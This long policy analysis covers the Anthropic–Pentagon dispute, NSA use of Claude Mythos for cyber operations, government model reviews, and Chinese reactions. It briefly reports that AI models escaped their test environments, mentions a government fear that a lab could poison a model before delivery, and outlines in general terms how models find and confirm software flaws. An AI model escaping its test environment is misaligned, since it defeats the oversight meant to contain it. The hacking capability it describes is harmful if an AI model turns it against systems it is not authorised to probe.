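OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, a deal Altman called "definitely rushed". The company announced prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. These appear to cover everything Anthropic had asked for and more. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that OpenAI can enforce the terms only by ending the contract, and that Anthropic had also assumed it was free to end its contract.

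The Intercept reads the OpenAI agreement as allowing any use that the government considers legal. OpenAI rejects this and says its restrictions are in the signed contract. Even if OpenAI is right, it could object only if it knew the military had violated them, and on a classified network it might not find out.

Duffy worries more broadly that foreign customers will stop believing that American technology companies are free of government influence. The use of a supply-chain designation against Anthropic made this more likely, because Congress wrote the supply-chain laws with foreign adversaries in mind. Analysts usually cite Huawei and ZTE of China and Kaspersky of Russia as the intended targets. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* observed that China's DeepSeek had no such designation when Hegseth moved against Anthropic. The Pentagon and the Navy had,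 however, banned their staff from using DeepSeek's chatbot.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco it challenged Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation made under section 3252, a defense procurement law that grew out of concerns in 2010 about foreign tampering with military computer systems. In Washington it sued in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review the other designation, which Hegseth made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

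Anthropic won in San Francisco, where Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do either. She also held that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott the company.

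Her ruling cites undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. The government then raised a narrower concern, that Anthropic might "poison" a later version of the model before handing it over. Anthropic's lack of access also matters for attribution. If an American military unit used Claude Gov to break into a Chinese network, Anthropic would probably have no record of it and could not honestly vouch for what its model had done.

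The D.C. Circuit took the narrower fear seriously and upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion, explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior every time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever.

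The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit decided he had excluded it for refusing a contract term, which the First Amendment does not protect in the same way. The courts disagreed less about the wording of the two laws, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252.

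In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the government's case without suggesting sabotage. He argues that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may do so. It is less clearly a reason to bar the company from other people's contracts.

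Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, wrote that under the majority's interpretation, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling has also reduced the independence of OpenAI, Google and xAI, though none of them was a party to the case. A lab inclined to refuse a request now has to weigh losing its defense business, and perhaps customers who also work for the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

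For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and contractors' defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Trump's ban on use across the government and Hegseth's wider boycott remain blocked. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

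The lawsuits are the best evidence that Anthropic is not an arm of the state. If the government controlled Anthropic, it would not have needed to threaten the company, and the company would not have sued the Pentagon twice. The lawsuits are weaker evidence that a lab could resist pressure that never became public, since Anthropic's refusal reached the courts partly because both sides had already gone to the press.

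### The Air Force's order to contractors

In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told many of the largest US military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to "stand by", which meant they did not have to remove anything for the time being, though the guidance could change again with the litigation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes both letters. A Pentagon official told the Times that the suspension was temporary and that the order to purge Anthropic across the department was absolute.

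The companies caught between the Air Force and Anthropic said little. Lockheed Martin, the largest of them, declined to discuss the letter and said that it follows the direction of the president and the department. It expected "minimal impacts" because it does not depend on any single language model. Its answer shows how much influence the government has without a new law. The Air Force did not need to deal with Anthropic, because it could press Anthropic's customers.

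The reversal also shows that the government struggles to do without Anthropic. Its officials had misjudged the timing of the break, as Anthropic announced Claude Mythos less than two months later. "Panic set in," a former official told the Times. The NSA kept using Mythos under an exception. The quarrel could therefore look less than sincere from Beijing, since one part of the Pentagon called Anthropic a threat while another used the company's most dangerous product.

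### The June 2026 bar on foreign access

In June the administration barred foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had developed Mythos, from using the model. It lifted the ban two weeks later without a public explanation. The ban apparently ended on June 30, the day Anthropic overcame its "latest spat" with the administration, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had described the talks as an effort to restore access to Fable, a separate Anthropic model, so the restriction may have covered more than Mythos.

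Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, described the order as the first use of export controls on AI models and was astonished that the target was American. The order bears more directly on Anthropic's independence than the contract dispute does, because Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and accept the consequences, but had no comparable way to refuse an order about who could use its product. The ban applied to customers with no connection to the military, and for two weeks the government decided which Anthropic staff could work on the model.

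After the ban, a rival state would also find it harder to interpret an ordinary loss of access. Before June 2026, the likely explanation was a commercial decision or a breach of the terms of service. Since then, an order from Washington has also been a reasonable guess, and because the ban was lifted without explanation, foreigners have no way to know when the government might impose another.

### Government review of new models

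The administration had resisted reviewing models until Mythos alarmed it. In May 2026 Trump abandoned a draft executive order that would have required companies to submit models for a government safety review. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, was among those who persuaded him that a 90-day review would help Chinese competitors. In August the administration called in executives from the largest labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them it would review new models.

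The reviewers are to make sure that a model cannot help anyone make biological weapons, break into classified American systems or penetrate the networks that control nuclear weapons. Open models, whose code users can download and modify, are exempt, including many of the leading Chinese ones. An executive whose company had received a briefing told the Times that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. In practice, the US government examines American labs' closed models more closely than it does their Chinese rivals.

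Such a review is a safety measure, and most governments would want one for models that can break into secure networks. It also lets officials learn early what each model can do. To find out whether a model could break into a classified American system, testers have to measure how well it attacks protected networks, and the same skill would work against a Chinese network. There is no public evidence that the reviewers share their results with the NSA or Cyber Command. But the Director of National Intelligence has also run AI policy at the White House since October, so a foreign government has little reason to assume that the results are not shared.

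## Lab models in US cyber operations

The use of the labs' models for hacking bears more directly on counter-intrusion than any of their other ties to the government. A company that defends itself against Chinese intruders may also supply the agencies that break into Chinese networks. The evidence, mostly from anonymous officials speaking to reporters, leaves little doubt that the NSA uses Claude Mythos and suggests fairly strongly that the agency has used it to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. There is no public evidence that a lab's own employees have taken part in a break-in.

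### Talks about Chinese power grids

In late February 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over contract terms, the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was discussing AI-powered hacking tools with leading AI companies. The tools would automate reconnaissance of power grids, utilities and sensitive networks in China and other adversary countries, looking for software flaws that the military could exploit in a war, according to OODA Loop's summary of the article, *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks* adds that the findings would go into US war plans and that officials had not decided which companies would take part.

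This is weak evidence about the labs. Several people who knew of the plans spoke to the newspaper, but they described talks, which may not have led to anything.

Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, is responsible for bringing AI into offensive and defensive operations. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) quotes him on the fear that AI would hit civilian targets. He said that if the military were to "train a model to go hack an entire country", it would know beforehand about the hospitals and schools, and that Cyber Command would never release such a tool without human oversight. He was speaking hypothetically, but because he spoke on the record, Chinese readers can more easily believe that Cyber Command has considered the possibility, even without the Financial Times' reporting.

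US officials accuse Chinese hackers of doing the same thing to American power grids and water systems in the Volt Typhoon campaign.

### The NSA's access to Mythos

Axios' *Scoop* reported on April 19 that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos model, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two sources described the NSA's use but did not explain its purpose, and one said other parts of the Pentagon used the model too. Anthropic had given about 40 organizations access and named only 12 of them. Most other organizations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws, so the story gave no particular reason to think the NSA was attacking anyone. Reuters (2026), in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, could not immediately verify the story.

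A month later the New York Times reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorized the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Mythos model. The article, reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), explains that the spy agencies were short of Nvidia's newest chips, which the latest versions of ChatGPT required, while Mythos could also run on the previous generation. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for more computing power, but Congress still had to agree, and new data centers for classified work take a long time to build.

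Anthropic and the government were also finalizing a classified contract for the NSA. According to the officials, it left out the phrase "any lawful use", over which the Pentagon had broken with the company, and it kept the model away from Americans' data. The agency gave up little by accepting the data restriction, because the law already limits its spying on Americans. The officials described no limit on hacking foreign networks.

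### Engineers inside the agency

In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for "offensive cyber operations", and that the company had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use the model and adapt it for "specialized applications". The newspaper's sources expected Mythos to be useful for "infiltrating the networks of nations such as China or Iran", but did not know whether the engineers were assisting in live operations. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* gives the fullest account.

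Some coverage was less cautious. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* goes on to name China and Iran as the targets, but the article says only that Mythos "could be used" against them. An offensive program also includes much work that doesn't involve accessing foreign computers, such as building tools and testing them on copies of a target's software. Six engineers who adapt a model for such a program support American hacking but do not necessarily hack anyone themselves.

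The arrangement would be normal for this kind of work. In CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says cleared contractors have always worked beside government operators, and that only the tool has changed. But most of those contractors worked for defense companies that did not have a consumer product with users in rival countries or ban those users' accounts.

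The claim about the engineers is less well supported than the claim that the NSA uses Mythos. Tom's Hardware, The Decoder and CPO Magazine all relied on the Financial Times, so they count as one source. The newspaper's informants knew about the arrangement, and nobody has publicly contradicted them, but no official has confirmed their account.

### Tests on American and foreign networks

On June 11, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. He named General Rudd, the head of the NSA, as his source.

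An anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a milder version. In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) reported that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies to test the government's own systems. The model identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official cautioned that it had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The Economist's defense editor likewise wrote that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. In *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, Constantin (2026) observed that the more dramatic version was spreading faster than the facts. A foreign intelligence service might reasonably have preferred the senator's account, since he was named and was quoting the head of the NSA, while the officials giving the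 milder version were anonymous.

The same month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version, because the administration's bar on foreign users forced Anthropic to pull back the model's release. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose the model, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. The NSA's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, also lost access. They had been authorized to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations, including private companies, early access so that they could secure their software. Those companies lost access at the same time.

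The most direct report of use against foreign networks came in August, when current and former officials told the New York Times (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer) that the NSA was running critical tests of Mythos's ability to hack into highly protected foreign networks. The agency was also checking the US military's own defenses and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Officials called this use "experimental". Elsewhere, the Pentagon did not allow Claude to be used for intelligence analysis or writing code. A recently departed senior official said that shutting down the NSA's use of Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

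This is better evidence than the Financial Times report, because several officials with different positions described the work, and their account fits the earlier stories about access. But "seeking out potential weaknesses" can mean anything from studying software China is known to use to probing live Chinese computers. The officials did not describe a successful break-in.

### What the agencies and companies have confirmed

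Neither Anthropic nor the NSA has publicly confirmed the main claims, and their responses to three of the reports were much alike.

| Reported claim | Companies' response | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA uses Mythos (April) | Anthropic declined to comment | The Pentagon declined to comment; the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not respond |
| A classified contract will keep Anthropic's products at the NSA (May) | Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment because the work is classified | The NSA, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment; a White House spokesman complained of leaks and "unverified claims" |
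| Mythos found flaws in classified US systems (June) | Anthropic declined to comment | The NSA declined to comment |

None of them denied a claim outright, but they normally refuse to comment on classified work and would probably have done so even if a story had been wrong.

Officials have been more open about the NSA's general interest in the labs. "We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, told a conference on August 27. He said many conversations were under way with frontier companies, but did not name them or say which models the NSA used or whether any lab had given it an unreleased one (Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026)). In September David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, described a use closer to analysis than to hacking. He said the agency was looking at AI to triage far more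 of the data it collects, including intercepted foreign communications (Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026)).

### How a model finds and confirms a flaw

A model such as Mythos looks for flaws much as a human security researcher does, but far faster. It reads a program's code to find places where the program might mishandle unexpected input, such as a message longer than its programmers planned for. Many of the suspected flaws turn out not to be real. To check one, the model runs a private copy of the program, gives it the suspicious input and observes whether it fails as predicted. Repeating the test rules out a chance failure.

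A defender then writes a fix and tests it. An attacker has to turn the failure into access to someone else's computer, which usually takes more effort. The attempt may not succeed, since the target may run a different version of the program or have other protections. This is why the official who spoke to the Associated Press distinguished between finding flaws and exploiting them.

Attackers and defenders start with the same steps. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which describes the company's program for defenders, lists reviewing software, validating vulnerabilities, and developing and testing fixes. A lab that improves its model at the first two tasks for hospitals and banks also improves it for an intelligence agency. A rival state could not tell from a model's abilities or the lab's stated purpose whether the model was used mainly for offense.

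### Why the traces would not identify the operator

Most of this work happens on the operator's own machines. The instructions to the model, the failed attempts and the account used to pay for the computing would all stay there. An engineer in Shanghai investigating a break-in would find only the last step, an unfamiliar login or code that exploited a previously unknown flaw. The code might look machine-written, but that wouldn't identify the attacker, because many attackers now use AI to write code.

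Reconnaissance of live networks leaves more evidence, because the probes appear in the target's logs. But any computer connected to the internet receives such probes constantly, and a careful operator would disguise their origin.

Even if investigators somehow recognized that Mythos had been used, they would only have narrowed the suspects to Anthropic and the organizations it had given the model, about 150 in more than 15 countries by June. Other labs have since released models with similar abilities. Cyber Command has also built infrastructure that lets its operators switch models regardless of vendor or country, which further weakens the link between model and operator. Novotny told Axios that operators might even want "an open-source made-in-China model". Investigators could therefore find the marks of a Chinese model in an American military operation, or those of an American model in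 the work of a criminal with a stolen password.

The company's own records might settle the question in some cases, depending on how the agency gets access. Defense One points out that the NSA could use a model through a company-controlled service, run a version inside a government system, or receive access only to test classified networks. Anthropic would presumably have some record of requests to a service on its own servers. It would have no record of work on a classified network, as with Claude Gov, because such networks never connect to the public internet. A lab that opened its logs to prove its innocence to Beijing could therefore show only that the operation had not come through its commercial service.

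The remaining evidence is circumstantial, such as the choice of target. A lab retaliating against a thief would probably attack little besides its stolen files, so an attack on a power grid would point to a military. But an attack on the files could also come from US agencies, which would want to know what the thief had taken.

### Work for the state at OpenAI, Google and xAI

Most of the press reports are about Anthropic, probably in part because its dispute with the Pentagon gave officials on both sides a reason to talk. There is less public evidence about the other labs, and most of it concerns defense.

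OpenAI's Pentagon contract still excluded the NSA in May 2026, so the agency needed a separate deal to use its technology. Intelligence officials hoped the Anthropic contract would lead to one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By then OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, its competitor to Mythos, to federal, state and foreign governments. In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching vulnerabilities. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company said it had trained the model to be more cautious about users' intent, after a summer in which AI models had escaped their test environments.

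OpenAI also gives NATO's Communications and Information Agency access to advanced cybersecurity models, and the alliance has used up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help. OpenAI describes the work as protecting allied networks, and there is no public evidence of anything else. But Russia regards NATO as a military adversary, and can learn from OpenAI's website that the company works for NATO on a large scale.

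In their deals for classified work, Google and xAI both accepted "any lawful use", which covers any hacking that US law allows the military to do. On paper, the Pentagon therefore faces fewer restrictions on using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok than the NSA does on using Mythos. There is still no public evidence that the Pentagon has used either model to break into a system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said that the department had made sure it had "multiple different providers" after one partner proved difficult (San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*). If one of those models were used in an operation, the Pentagon's ability to change suppliers would make it hard to know which.

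### Sharing threat information

Labs routinely warn one another about attackers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If several labs ban the same Chinese developer within a few days, a warning passed between companies is enough to explain it. The developer, who sees only the closed accounts, might suspect that the US government had ordered the bans.

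Some of what labs learn about people who misuse their models has military value. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. Anthropic was policing its own product, as any responsible company would, but in wartime this also produced intelligence about an enemy. It would be surprising if the Navy had learned of it only from the public report.

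The government has also arranged for the NSA to regularly receive information about the models themselves. On June 2 Trump signed a weaker version of the order on model reviews that he had abandoned in May. It directs the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other partners. They can decline to give early access but can't opt out of the testing, and they may never learn the results (Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026)). Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote that developers can't decline the label either.

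Other arrangements go through civilian agencies. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Early access also has support outside the Trump administration. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have it (Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026)). Foreign governments therefore have little reason to expect the practice to end with a change of president.

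The June order also directs the Treasury, with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. AI companies would work with it, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The clearinghouse's stated purpose is defensive, but the NSA is also the secretariat for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses to decide whether to tell a software maker about a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret for spying. A flaw that a lab reports to protect American hospitals would therefore reach an agency that sometimes has reasons to leave such flaws unpatched.

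## How Beijing describes the labs

Chinese officials have accused Washington of using technology companies for military purposes, but none appears to have publicly accused a frontier lab of taking part in an attack on China. State media, scholars and technology writers go further, but they disagree about whether a company such as Anthropic serves the US government, manipulates it or is its victim.

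### The Minister of State Security

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. His ministry is responsible for catching American spies, so his view of the labs probably matters more than a diplomat's. In September 2026 he published an article on the risks of AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes the article in English.

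Chen listed six risks, starting with the political risk that "hostile forces" would use AI to spread rumors cheaply. He also warned about hacking, and named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find large numbers of software flaws and carry out complex attacks automatically, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

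He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. The phrase "countries and organizations" could refer to the NSA, the labs or a criminal gang, though a Chinese reader who followed the news would probably think of the NSA first.

Chen could have made a stronger accusation, since the press had already reported the NSA's work with Mythos and his ministry had publicly accused the NSA of hacking before. Perhaps the ministry had no evidence of an attack with Mythos, or had evidence but did not want to reveal its source. Chen may also have held back for diplomatic reasons, because President Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States on September 24.

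Chen also used the article to promote Chinese technology. He criticized "closed-source ecosystems" and called AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. The two models he named are closed, while Chinese labs are major suppliers of open models. He did not discuss China's own hacking. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. It identified two members of the group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

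### Ministry spokespeople

China's foreign ministry came closest to calling the companies instruments of the US government. A Shenzhen TV reporter asked about the Financial Times report that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to probe China's power grids. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the US government "asks major tech companies to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, March 3, 2026). "Targets" here probably means "goals".

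Mao accused Washington of making a request, but she did not name any lab or claim that any company had agreed to it. She said that American attacks on Chinese infrastructure, and what she called "pre-positioning" (gaining hidden access for later use), began before AI was developed. She did not allege that the United States had already used AI to attack China. She said China had raised its concerns through several channels and would protect itself with "all measures necessary".

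Her claim about the request was largely true, and she could make it without secret intelligence because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was already public.

Eight days later Jiang Bin, a spokesman for the defense ministry, criticized the "unrestricted application of AI by the military" and the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. He warned that algorithms with the power to decide life and death could bring about the world of the film *The Terminator*. AFP's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026) reports his remarks alongside the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and its approval of xAI's Grok for classified use. Jiang was objecting to much the same thing that Anthropic had refused to permit, but the words AFP quotes from him mention no company.

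In September, the foreign ministry apparently didn't raise Anthropic's ties to the NSA when it responded to an essay by the company's CEO, Dario Amodei. The essay warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and called for continued limits on chip sales to China. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered Amodei much as he might have answered a hawkish senator, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

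### State media

State media are blunter about Anthropic. On August 30, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, criticized the company and set a condition for the AI talks that the two governments were planning before Xi's visit. It said the United States would first have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account often signals official thinking.

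This demand makes Washington answerable for how the labs behave, whether or not it directs them. If Beijing holds to that principle, the US government could not easily escape blame for a lab's hack-back by showing that it had not ordered it. The account also called for all parties to jointly draw the line between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition", which would give China a say in whether copying an American model was a security matter.

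Other state outlets describe Anthropic as pushing its government toward confrontation. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complains that Anthropic's May 14 policy paper urged Washington to take tougher measures to slow Chinese AI. According to ABC News, the Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

These articles reverse Mao's account, in which the government makes demands of the companies. The difference would matter if a lab struck back at a Chinese intruder. An official who believed the newspapers might blame Anthropic's own hostility to China, while one who believed Mao would blame Washington. Beijing has used both versions in public within a few months and could choose whichever suited it.

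### Silence on the engineers inside the NSA

No Chinese official appears to have replied publicly to the June report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA. This is surprising because the report named China as a likely target and supported Mao's complaint better than the evidence she had in March.

Spokespeople mostly answer reporters' questions, so it's possible that nobody asked about the story. Beijing may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel before the summit, but the foreign ministry did discuss espionage in early June, when Mao answered the Five Eyes warning about false job advertisements. Beijing's silence is poor evidence that it was unconcerned, since reports of private worry followed within two months.

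### How Chinese experts read the Pentagon dispute

Chinese commentators wrote a great deal about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Few treated it as staged, and many enjoyed it. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found that irony was the strongest emotion in Chinese social media reactions. The irony was that the Western lab that had done the most to call China a threat now faced a label meant for foreign adversaries.

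The more serious commentators asked whether a US company can refuse its government. TMTPost, a leading Chinese business and technology outlet, concluded that companies trying to balance commerce and ethics were bound to lose, and that advanced AI had never had a "neutral zone". *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, a review by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found the same view in many Chinese articles. According to these articles, a company may decide whether to join a defense program, but it cannot dictate how the military uses what it supplies.

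Several writers blamed the labs for their own trouble, arguing that companies such as Anthropic had strengthened the government's claim to control AI by telling Washington it was vital to national security. Gao Lingyun, a Chinese researcher, said that national security had become "a political tool aimed at making enterprises serve its own interests", according to the Atlantic Council. In February, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy to pause training whenever a model reached certain danger thresholds. Some commentators took this as proof that company ethics always give way to state priorities.

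The Atlantic Council cautions that China's political apparatus uses the episode to portray American AI to audiences in China as chaotic and dangerous. It also concedes that the commentary points to a real contradiction, because US companies advertise their independence while the government claims a right to override it.

University scholars were more sympathetic to Anthropic. *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, quotes two of them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that punishing a company for its safeguards teaches the rest of the industry to value contracts over limits. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University warned that forced militarization would blur the line between the commercial and military sectors and could make security reviews "purely cosmetic". Both treated Anthropic's refusal as sincere and expected the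 punishment to make the labs less independent.

Jiang's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University studies Anthropic as a political actor with aims of its own. One of the center's analyses lists Anthropic's limits on military work, frequent threat reports and new research institute as groundwork for the company's campaign for a global pause in AI development. Many of those threat reports concern Chinese hackers. The analysis implies that they are company advocacy, which is a milder charge than the foreign ministry makes against American security firms.

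The clearest argument for Anthropic's independence appeared in Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the Chinese nationalist news site Guancha. According to ChinaTalk, the column conceded that Anthropic had joined in America's story of technological competition with China, but argued that the company feared the spread of powerful AI in anyone's hands and so could both accuse Chinese companies and refuse the US military, drawing "red lines in both directions".

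All of this writing predates the reports that the NSA was using Mythos. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) used the order and the company's statement about it to examine American AI policy. This was reasonable, since the order came one day after Amodei published an essay on how governments should regulate AI.

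### Mandiant, Volt Typhoon and the Time Service Center

Chinese officials were suspicious of American security companies well before the current labs had any role in hacking. In June 2023 Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm owned by Google, reported that hackers had exploited an email security product to spy "in support of the People's Republic of China". Their targets included Southeast Asian foreign ministries and organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. In response, Wang Wenbin, then a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that American cybersecurity companies had become "accomplices" in the US government's "political smear" of other countries (Associated Press, *China calls Google's hacking claims 'far-fetched and unprofessional'*, 2023).

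Mandiant, which is owned by a frontier lab's parent company, had only published a report naming an intruder, one of the mildest forms of counter-intrusion. Wang, a Chinese official, still linked the company to the US government. He did not claim that Washington had ordered the report, though, and he accused the industry of helping with propaganda, which is much less serious than helping with espionage.

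"Accomplice" is also a stock word. In July 2026, after the United States and Paraguay made claims about Chinese hackers, spokesperson Lin Jian urged "relevant countries" not to become accomplices in spreading false information (Global Times' *China opposes spreading false cybersecurity information for political purposes* (2026)). Beijing presumably does not believe that US intelligence controls Paraguay, so the word probably means little more than publicly siding with Washington.

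In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state body, published a series of reports calling the Volt Typhoon campaign, which Washington attributes to China, an American fabrication. The reports accused US companies, including Microsoft, of working with US intelligence agencies to spread the story. This is closer to a claim of organized cooperation than Wang's remark was, but the alleged cooperation still consisted of telling a false story about China.

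In October 2025 the MSS made a much graver accusation, against the NSA alone. It said the agency had attacked the National Time Service Center, which generates China's standard time and supplies it to telecommunications, finance, power, transport and defense. According to the ministry, the NSA exploited flaws in a foreign phone brand's messaging service in 2022 to steal data from the phones of the center's staff. The ministry said that in 2023 and 2024 the agency used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" against the center's internal networks and tried to get into a key timing system. Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of 'special cyberattack weapons'* (2025) reports that the ministry said it had evidence but showed none in its post. The US Embassy did not address the accusation.

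The ministry did not name the foreign phone brand or accuse it of helping the NSA, perhaps for commercial reasons or because it believed the company was also a victim. A lab that adapts its model for the NSA could not count on the same treatment, because it has done work for the agency, unlike a phone maker whose software contains a flaw.

Chinese officials still bring up the attack on the time center. In August 2026 the FBI and the Justice Department seized the domains of two platforms that they said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against US infrastructure. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), published by the Global Times, reports that Lin Jian called the announcement baseless and complained that Washington had never responded to the attack on the time center. The article does not quote him on AI models.

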